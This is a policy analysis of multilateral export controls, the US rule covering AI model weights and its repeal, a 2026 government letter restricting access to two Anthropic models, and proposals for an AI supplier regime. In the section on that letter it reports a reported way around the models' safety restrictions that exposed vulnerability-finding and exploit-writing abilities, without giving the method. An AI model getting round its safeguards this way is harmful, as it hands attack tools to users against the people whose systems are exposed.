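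China's veto is the most visible obstacle to India's admission to the NSG, and EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* calls it the greatest, but it is not the only one. Diplomats told Kimball that several governments had joined China in asking for more consultations, including some that publicly supported India. Hibbs reports that several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific still did not want to admit India or Pakistan in 2024. An official from one government in the group told him that India had been "difficult" in the other regimes, which it joined between 2016 and 2018. China's open opposition lets these governments avoid a quarrel with India, so it is unclear how many would object if China changed its position.

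American pressure probably worked better in 2008 because the countries openly holding out were small and on good terms with Washington, and China did not want to block the waiver alone. By 2016 China was willing to object openly. India also had less to gain from membership, because the waiver already lets it import nuclear fuel and equipment for its inspected plants, and Hibbs thinks membership would add little to that trade. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025) did not mention India or any other applicant, and in June 2026 India was still seeking support. Slovakia offered a "constructive approach" (Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, 2026).

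### Agreeing controls without the objector

Governments that cannot change a regime's list can still agree to change their national lists. This was legally harder for the EU, because the European Commission can add items to the common EU list only to reflect international commitments that the member states have accepted, and the states, not the Commission, are the members of the regimes. A Russian veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement therefore also blocked the usual way of adding items to the EU list.

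Some governments responded with national controls, which created gaps inside the EU's single market. If Spain controlled a machine and a neighbour did not, a trader could move it to the neighbour and export it from there. By 2025 more than half of EU members had controls beyond the common list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

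The Commission found a way around the veto in these steps:

1. In January 2024 it proposed adding the blocked items to the EU list once the member states had confirmed that they were committed to controlling them.
2. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted such commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".
3. On 8 September the Commission adopted a new list under Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation, with the extra items in a separate "500 series".
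4. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had two months to object. Neither stopped the change, and the list took effect on 15 November.

This is a generous reading of Article 17(1), because Wassenaar itself had made no such decision. It also still requires unanimity, though within a smaller group, since all 27 EU governments had to accept the commitments. But they did so again on 15 April 2026, which allowed the Commission to add a second group of items that November.

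The chip entries show how detailed these parallel controls have become. The 2025 list covered chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000. The 2026 list added data-centre chips with scores as low as 1,600 if their density, the score divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip with a score of 2,400 therefore needs a licence if its area is 400 square millimetres (a density of 6), but this entry would not cover it if the area were 500 (a density of 4.8).

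Countries outside the EU have adopted similar controls. Britain added its own 500-series entries in December 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), and New Zealand introduced national controls on some electronics, computers and manufacturing equipment in October 2025. Norway implements the EU list through its own export regulation, so it was likely to copy the latest additions, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

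The United States gives other governments a commercial reason to match its export controls. In September 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for quantum computers, certain chip-making machines and other items that were not on the Wassenaar list. It also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. If a country has an equivalent control on one of these items, American firms can generally send that item there without applying for a licence, which makes it easier for the country's own firms to buy it. The department publishes a table of which countries qualify for which items.

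For chip-making equipment, the United States needed only a few partners because Dutch and Japanese firms make much of the most advanced machinery. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding on restricting sales to China, but they did not publish a text. Japan and the Netherlands put their own controls into force later that year, without naming China as the target. If each government accepts a proposal 99 per cent of the time, as assumed earlier, all three would accept it 97 per cent of the time.

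A small group can still have an overbearing member. In October 2023 the United States unilaterally extended its controls to two older generations of machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The decision led to calls for a common EU position, because the Netherlands had little chance of resisting Washington alone. CoCom's European members had complained about American re-export rules for much the same reason.

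The broader proposal is a "Wassenaar minus one", in which all the members except Russia would agree on controls. American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or working without it in January 2024, according to the CSIS analysis. The existing rules don't allow the other members to expel Russia without its agreement, and CSIS did not expect it to leave voluntarily. Ghebregergis and colleagues use the same phrase for what the EU did in 2025. In that sense part of the proposal is already in operation, but without a single list or a body that meets to revise it.

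### Whether consensus is worth the delay

The main argument for consensus is that it keeps major suppliers in the group. Russia would hardly have joined Wassenaar if the Western members could have outvoted it on every new control, and France would probably have stayed out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group on those terms.

This argument depends on what the objecting government sells. Russia is a major exporter of arms and nuclear reactors, so rules on those goods would lose much of their value without it. But it is not an important supplier of advanced chip-making machines, so its veto of a control on them delays agreement among the countries that make them, even though its consent would have added little. China matters much more as a potential alternative supplier, and it was never in Wassenaar.

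Defenders of consensus can also argue that governments are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. This seems reasonable, particularly because nobody can force them to obey, but the nuclear record is mixed. Russia supplied fuel to an Indian power station after 1992 and justified it on safety grounds. China has continued to export reactors to Pakistan, claiming that it agreed to all the sales before 1992. Both governments had accepted the general rule but read its exceptions very broadly, and many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group objected in both cases. Some governments also accepted India's waiver only under pressure, so a consensus decision does not always mean that every member agrees with it.

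Majority voting would not solve the problem by itself. If Wassenaar's members had outvoted Russia on quantum computers, they still could not have made Russia control them, and the willing governments would have added the same entries to their national laws as they have now. But they would have had one common list, and the regime's information-sharing rules would have covered the new items. At present, if Norway refuses to license the export of a quantum computer, Wassenaar does not require it to notify Britain, because quantum computers are not on the Arrangement's list. The two governments would have to arrange such notifications themselves.

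## Export classification of AI model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced AI models to its control list. The entry, 4E091, was part of a larger rule on the spread of AI and AI chips, usually called the diffusion rule. The department never enforced the entry and repealed it in November 2026, but any later attempt to control weights will face the same problems.

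### What leaves the country

Suppose three foreign parties want access to an American company's closed model. A data-centre operator in Singapore wants a copy of the weights to run the model for local customers. A Brazilian bank wants to query the model over the internet. An Indian engineer has joined the company in San Francisco and needs to work on the weights.

The Singaporean operator would receive the file itself and could then run the model, alter it or pass it on without the company's help. This is the easiest case to classify, because emailing a file abroad is an export, just as mailing a drawing abroad is.

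The bank would receive only answers, while the weights stayed on the company's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". That advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), concerned cloud computing in general, but the same reasoning applies to a hosted model. If an answer contained controlled technology, such as unpublished instructions for building a listed lathe, the company might still need a licence to send it.

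Giving the engineer the weights could count as a deemed export to India, even though she never leaves California. If she could only query the model, her position would be closer to the bank's.

### What entry 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the diffusion rule, explains why the entry covered weights and not code. Developers often publish a model's basic design, and rivals can work out much of the rest, but training new weights can be far harder. The Bureau also feared that a thief could instantly send copies of stolen weights anywhere in the world.

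The entry covered a model's weights only if the model met three conditions:

- The developer had not published the weights.
- Training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a finished model, counted towards the total, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).
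- Training had taken more operations than the most powerful open model's. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that a closed model weaker than the best open one was exempt even above 10²⁶.

The Bureau did not think any existing model met the conditions, but expected the most advanced ones to meet them soon, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

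The exemption for open weights followed the Bureau's usual treatment of published technology. The rule also cited a 2024 report in which NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting open weights. But NTIA wanted the government to keep the option of restricting some of them later.

The destination rules for weights were simpler than those for chips:

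| Destination | Weights under 4E091 | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if their parent companies were too | Much the same, if the buyer certified that it would follow certain conditions |
| Most other countries | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Small quantities without a licence; larger ones up to a national quota, or more for approved data centres |
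| China, other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | The existing strict controls |

The rule treated Singapore and India much like China for weights, and gave the middle tier easier terms mainly for chips. The Singaporean operator probably could not have obtained a copy of the model. The Brazilian bank could have used it freely, since the rule put no new restrictions on hosted access. The Indian engineer would not have needed a licence if she was a permanent regular employee, because the National Law Review reports that the rule exempted such staff at companies based in the United States or the partner countries.

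American controls could also apply to model weights trained abroad on certain American-designed chips. For example, a French company that had trained a sufficiently large closed model in France on such chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil.

### Three models under the rule

Suppose that the most powerful open model has taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that three new models appear in turn.

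Model A is a closed American model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It is above the threshold and ahead of the best open model, so 4E091 covers it. Its developer can send the weights to a German company in Frankfurt under the exception for partners, but would probably not get a licence to send them to Brazil.

Model B took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its developer publishes the weights, so 4E091 does not apply to them, and anyone can download them, including a weapons laboratory in China. After that release, Model A is weaker than the best open model by the rule's measure, so its developer no longer needs a licence under 4E091 to send its weights to Beijing.

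**Model C** is a closed model that an American company makes by training Model B for another 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Its total of 4.5 × 10²⁶ exceeds Model B's, so it does not qualify as a weaker model. But the rule had a separate exemption for closed models built on open ones, provided that the extra training was small enough. Published accounts disagree about the limit:

| Account | Limit on extra training (whichever is higher) | Limit for Model C | Result |
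|---|---|---|---|
| National Law Review | 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25% of the best open model's training | 10²⁶ | Exempt |
| Mondaq | 10²⁵ operations, or 10% of the training | 4 × 10²⁵ | Licence needed |

The higher limit seems more likely because a related rule, in a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, let approved foreign data centres fine-tune a controlled model by up to 25 per cent of its original training.

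*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, criticises what happened to Model A as a "ratchet effect" in which each better open model exempts more closed ones. The Bureau defended the exemption by arguing that nobody who wanted to threaten the United States would bother to steal a closed model less powerful than one they could download. This is convincing if the number of operations used in training ranks models correctly by power. If Model A were better than Model B at finding software flaws despite its smaller training run, an adversary would still have a reason to steal Model A.

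### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The department "announced" a rescission in one version of its press release and said it had "initiated" one in the other. The difference mattered because an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to remove an old one.

The department took 18 months to do so. It sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In March it also denied that it was bringing back the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

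GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the promise not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. A company that exported a controlled model without a licence would therefore have broken a valid regulation, even though the government had promised not to enforce it.

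The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in an interim rule on remote access to chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule removed 4E091, the American control list's entry for weights, and the related claim over weights trained abroad on American equipment. The repeal took effect at once, although the Bureau is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). As of December 2026, general restrictions can still apply to unpublished weights, including restrictions on sales to military intelligence services.

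The same rule tightened control over hosted computing. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. WilmerHale notes that the diffusion rule let small buyers import more than twice as much without a licence. Tom's Hardware puts that older allowance at 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the new threshold equals fewer than 850 of them.

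The Bureau says that, besides chip rental, the licence requirement can also apply if a data centre customer based elsewhere provides advanced AI models to a Chinese company. A model developer may therefore have to answer questions about its own customers before the data centre it uses can buy chips. WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises all of this, because the Bureau had earlier asked Congress for a new act covering remote access, which Congress had not passed.

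### The letter to Anthropic

The government had already used export controls to restrict hosted access to particular models. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access two new models, Mythos and Fable. According to public reports quoted in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, another American company had warned officials about a way round the models' safety restrictions that gave users access to tools for finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

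Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. It could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it turned the models off for everyone. On 26 June, a second letter exempted selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported in July that Fable had returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

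The letter reversed two of the diffusion rule's main choices:

| Kind of access | Diffusion rule | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of closed weights sent abroad | Licence, unless exempt | Licence |
| Foreign customer queries the hosted model | No new restriction | Licence |
| Foreign employee in the United States | Permanent regular staff exempt | Licence |

It cited two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and the Bureau's power to require a licence when an export might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither depended on 4E091, so the November repeal did not remove them. According to Mondaq, it is novel to claim that access to a model is an export.

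The government never published the letter in the Federal Register. A published entry gives companies a threshold to check before they release a model, whereas Anthropic learned of the restriction days after releasing Fable. But a letter is much faster, and the government can use it to address a specific danger that no measure of training would reveal, such as a newly discovered way around a safeguard.

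At the government's request, another developer released its next models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials, an arrangement it described as temporary. Open models faced less scrutiny. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press in August, objected that the government's risk review excluded these models, including capable Chinese ones that American firms already used.

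### Weights under European, British and Chinese rules

An exporter in the EU or Britain would start with the control list. The EU's recent computing additions cover quantum computers and powerful chips, which are easier to define by performance than trained models are. Weights might still fall under another entry if they were technology or software for a listed item. For example, a closed model built only to correct errors in a listed lathe could qualify, but a general-purpose model that can answer some questions about lathes probably would not count as "required" for one.

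Either model could also need a licence under the catch-all controls, for example if the exporter knew the customer wanted it for a missile programme.

China's leading developers have been publishing weights that the American rule would not have controlled. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that allows almost any use, and Moonshot AI promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3 in July. The Chinese government evidently tolerated at least the GLM-5.2 release, but that is little evidence of how it would treat a Chinese company that wanted to sell closed weights abroad.

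*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares policy on open models in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to publish an advanced model. To agree on a shared export rule, governments would therefore have to resolve differences over publication as well as sales.

### What a Wassenaar entry would need

Wassenaar members do not publish failed proposals, so a government could have suggested an entry for weights without outsiders hearing of it. Anyone drafting one would first need a parameter that officials can check. Training compute is awkward because, unlike the precision of a lathe, nobody can measure it by examining the product. A common approximation for language models is:

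Training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the fragments of text from which it learns, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the American threshold. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. An official who had the weights file could count the parameters but would have to rely on the developer's records for the number of tokens. This estimate also leaves out some later training, and for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, it counts only the active ones.

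The entry would also have to deal with altered copies:

| Copy | How someone makes it | Effect of counting operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Trains the original further | The total rises, so the copy stays under control |
| Compressed | Stores the numbers less precisely, or removes some | The training history is unchanged, so the copy stays under control if the entry counts it |
| Distilled | Trains a new model on the original's answers | The new model may fall below the threshold |

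The American rule expressly extended to fine-tuned and compressed copies made abroad on covered equipment. Distillation is harder to control. A model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train could be used to train a smaller one with only 2 × 10²⁵, and the smaller model may learn much of what made the original worth controlling. The entry could add the original's operations to the total, but officials would then need to know where the training data came from and how many of the original model's answers were enough to count. A foreign company could also collect the answers through ordinary hosted access and train the smaller model in its own country, without any controlled weights crossing a border.

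Under Wassenaar's general notes, published weights would be exempt without a specific exemption for them. Whether weights are classed as technology or software would matter more for closed models. The American entry, 4E091, treated weights as technology, which the E denotes. If Wassenaar classed them as software instead, its retail software exemption might cover a closed model that anyone could buy and install. Members could prevent this by classing weights as technology or by withholding the retail exemption, as they do for information-security software.

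They would also have to decide which models count as open. Some developers let anyone download their weights but restrict what users may do with them or who may pass them on. As with paid databases, a contractual ban on sharing could keep such a model out of the public domain.

An exemption for models weaker than the most powerful open model would suit Wassenaar because the control would loosen automatically as open models improved, without a decision that Russia or any other member could block. But the members would have to agree on which open model was the most powerful. If a Chinese company had made it, they might not know how many operations were used to train it, and the company would have no duty to tell them.

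### Whether training compute is the right measure

The Bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. One objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the operations needed for a given performance halved every year, for example, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028, well below a threshold fixed at the 2025 figure.

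Defenders of the threshold can reply that the largest training runs are growing too. The Bureau observed in 2025 that leading developers were increasing the scale of their runs several-fold each year, so the most advanced models should stay above the threshold. This works for protecting a lead over rivals, but less well for keeping a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, from everyone who might misuse it, because that ability remains just as dangerous after more advanced models appear. Officials could lower the threshold, but each reduction would subject more harmless models to controls, and in Wassenaar it would need every member's consent.

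The other main objection is that two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do. Better data or more careful fine-tuning can make one more capable, and some models do better by working longer on each question. The diffusion rule itself included a warning that models trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons. Training such a specialised model might take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

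Mondaq describes Fable as essentially Mythos with added safeguards. Training compute would therefore also hardly distinguish the two models, although the developer had thought only Fable safe for public release. Treating them alike makes sense for controlling weights, because someone who stole Fable's weights might be able to remove the safeguards, but for hosted access the safeguards are the main difference between them.

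The best argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins and plan for a licence. Tests of dangerous abilities require a working model, and their results depend on how skilfully the testers question it. Governments could use compute to choose which models to test, then base the licence on the results. This approach would still miss small specialised models unless they had a separate control-list entry, and Wassenaar members would need tests whose results they all accepted.

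Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes basing regulation of advanced AI on the company instead, using measures such as its annual spending on AI research or computing. This could help governments identify which developers to watch, but an export office would still have to decide which of a company's files needed a licence. If all of them did, the company would need permission to send even a small email-sorting model abroad. A start-up that spent too little to be covered could still export a dangerous biological model without a licence.

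## Arguments for and against an AI regime built on these models

Wassenaar's members could add AI chips or model weights to their list only if Russia agreed, and China does not belong to the group. Several authors have therefore proposed a new institution for AI. The most detailed proposals concern chips, but some of the arguments for them also apply to weights.

### Who proposes what

One proposal is a regime limited to allies, modelled on CoCom. Wolf and Weinstein, in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, argued that the allied response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given a core group of countries the chance to create an additional regime. CSIS published *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* after the American chip controls of October 2022. In 2023, Marks called for a new CoCom against China, with effective enforcement.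 Officials discussed a similar idea, "Wassenaar minus one", in 2024.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a regime modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead. His "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar members from selling large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country whose AI rules fell short of international standards. An International AI Agency would help set the standards and check compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. By his estimate, the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

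*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes its common lists from Wassenaar but adds powers Wassenaar never had. A council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would set the thresholds for chips and decide how many each class of buyer could have. Violators could face fines, lose their export privileges or be cut off from chip-design software.

Other authors consider the buyer's position. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and urges a group of other countries to build advanced models together. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, doubt that most countries could keep up with the leading developers. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access and using open models as partial insurance.

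A supplier group for AI makes sense if five things are true:

1. A few governments control the supply.
2. They agree on the danger and on whom to refuse.
3. They can define the item and detect its movement.
4. They can change the rules as fast as the technology changes.
5. Buyers cannot get a substitute from outside the group.

### How many suppliers there are

Advanced chips have fewer suppliers than most goods under the older regimes. Belfield notes that each of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use goods has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement among five governments could cover them. A new regime could also include Taiwan, which belongs to none of the existing ones.

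The most capable models also come from only a few firms, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that these firms are in the United States and China. A club of allies would therefore contain only one of the two main suppliers. New suppliers can also appear overnight, because anyone with a copy of the weights can hand out as many copies as they like, whereas a chip buyer cannot make more chips.

### Whether the suppliers agree on the target

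In Belfield's account, the chip-making countries cooperate because they worry about China's capabilities and because they are allied with the United States. But they have much more to lose than CoCom's members did. According to Marks, American trade with China grew from $5.2 billion in 1982 to $690.6 billion in 2022, before adjusting for inflation. China can also retaliate. Its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026. That month its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip rules, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

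The American position is not settled either. The government still allows Nvidia to sell China its second-tier AI chip, the H200, under licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its November rule on remote access to chips, it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale takes this as evidence of a split within the government. When Washington asks Dutch or Japanese officials to block sales of chip-making machines, they may wonder why an American company can sell H200s. CoCom's European members had similar complaints about American exceptions.

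Agreement on weights would be harder, because suppliers could be worried about two different dangers. If they fear a stronger China, they should share models with allies, but if they fear that anyone might use a model to break into computers, customers in allied countries are a risk too. The American letter to Anthropic in June 2026 at first made no distinction between allies and rivals. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned in response that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

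One argument against AI export controls is that allies could respond by building their own systems and becoming new suppliers, as Europe did in satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

### Whether anyone can see the item move

One argument for controlling chips is that officials can define them by measured performance and smugglers have to move a physical object. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls assume governments can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice if it passes through a third country, and prevent a refused buyer from renting the same computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls do not themselves provide these abilities. Diversion through third countries evidently remains a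 problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the American rule of November 2026 cited it as the reason to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

Belfield would begin with a registry of advanced chips. Six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, could report enough transfers to start it. Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips, which he thinks would probably be enough because anyone training a leading model needs a great many. Suppose the registry lists 100,000 chips and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them. Inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen chips have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the smugglers have taken only 100, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. The method is therefore much better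 at catching someone equipping a large data centre than someone who wants a few chips.

Future chips could also help to verify their own location. A server would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip 200 km away can reply in roughly two milliseconds, while one 8,000 km away needs at least 80. Belfield expects a chip diverted from Europe to China to reply a few microseconds late, but the delay would be tens of milliseconds, which is easier to measure. A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

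Neither method detects renting, because a Malaysian data centre can keep every chip where the registry lists it and still sell the computing time to a Chinese company. Under the November rule, exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This requirement is a version of the old end-user statement, and H+H Metalform's "milk separators" showed that a false statement can work.

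Weights are much harder to track. A thief can copy them without shipping anything through customs, and the owner still has the original, so nothing is missing. Developers' own security therefore matters more than border controls. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

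### Whether the rules can keep up

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in 2026 that the lead on its index of model capabilities had changed hands about every seven weeks. Wassenaar revises its lists once a year, so the lead would change about seven times between revisions, and a list of named models would soon be out of date. A rule based on a threshold would be less affected, because members would not have to name the leading model. But a rule like 4E091, which exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, could exempt different models each time the lead among open models changed.

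Chips change more slowly, but the United States was still late to restrict some of them, even though it had no partners to persuade. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia's H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. That was a year after the first major controls. A regime without a Russian veto would avoid one cause of delay, but its officials would still need time to notice that a threshold was set at the wrong level.

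Rapid progress also helps chip suppliers. Belfield argues that buyers gain little from stockpiling advanced chips, because newer ones soon make them uncompetitive. A country that loses access therefore falls further behind with each generation, unless it can make its own.

### Whether outsiders can supply a substitute

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chip industry, and that China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That estimate suits a government defending its controls. The low orders are harder to interpret. Buyers with no good alternative would normally want all the H200s they could get, but Beijing may be discouraging them. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* warns that China is rapidly improving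 its AI chips and expanding its cloud services abroad. The fifth premise probably still holds for the best chips, but a regime cannot rely on it for long.

Wassenaar's annual updates may be too slow to control model weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and in July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If Wassenaar's members agreed in December to control a new kind of closed model, an open model could be expected to match it between April and July, before the next plenary and perhaps before some members had put the new entry into law.

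The gap between open and closed models can be larger on difficult tasks than it is overall. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American tests of Kimi K3, the open Chinese model of July 2026, on 41 recent flaws in a component of web browsers. The best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20 of them on average, and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these results are a better guide to what a thief might gain from the weights than to what an ordinary customer could do. Some closed weights may therefore be worth protecting even when open models are only months behind.

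Woodward and Rogoyski also recall the American attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. Researchers and volunteers spread the knowledge through publications and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The comparison is fair for weights that are already public but weaker for new models. A volunteer can write an encryption program at home, but only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and governments know who they are.

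### A club, a broad group or a treaty

| Design | Closest precedent | What it could do for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small club of allies | CoCom | Control advanced chips and the machines that make them | Has no say over Chinese open models |
| Broad group that includes China | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Set common limits on the most dangerous models | China would not accept chip controls aimed at itself |
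| Treaty with inspection | NPT and IAEA | Check large data centres | Slow to negotiate, and inspectors cannot count copies of a file |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better precedent than Wassenaar for an AI regime that includes China. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they helped to found it, but both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China might agree to keep some models from terrorists and criminals. The leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so such an agreement would have to limit publication as well as sales. It could not copy the existing regimes' exemptions for published information.

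Regimes for chips and for weights therefore seem to need different members. A chip regime works only while China stays outside it, because China is the buyer that the suppliers most want to refuse. A regime for weights could achieve little unless China joined, because Chinese companies supply the substitutes.

Chips are also easier to inspect than files, because large data centres are easy to find and inspectors can count the chips inside. The IAEA can detect missing uranium by comparing how much enters a plant with how much leaves, but copying a file leaves nothing missing. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train leading models with far less computing power or across scattered sites.

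He also expects some countries, possibly including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent a treaty that lets only some states have advanced chips, as many resent the NPT. He answers the charge that the treaty would antagonise China by arguing that existing controls cut off its access to advanced chips completely, while the treaty would offer a way to regain it. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2024, because China can buy H200s under licence.

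### What the US–China dialogue has produced

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue to take place within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

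There are few public results so far. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two sides had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks the governments had promised for November.

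None of this limits what either country may sell or publish, and the American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The incident channel could still lead to some common definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

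### The case for an imperfect regime

Supporters of controls can accept many of these criticisms and still argue that a delay is worth having. Anthropic argued in 2025 that chip controls would have the most effect while Chinese chips were much worse than American ones. It expected powerful AI perhaps by 2027 and thought the first country to develop it would gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument also depends heavily on the forecast. Delaying a rival by a year or two could be enough if one country can win a lasting advantage within a few years. The delay is worth much less if the advantage is temporary, and China still has a reason to build its own chips.

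A delay of a few months could also help with weights, if defenders use the time. A hospital or electricity company could use a closed model to find and repair flaws in its software before an open model gave attackers the same ability. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Foreign defenders would also need access, which the June letter took away. A better rule would keep the weights at home but let trusted foreign organisations use the hosted model.

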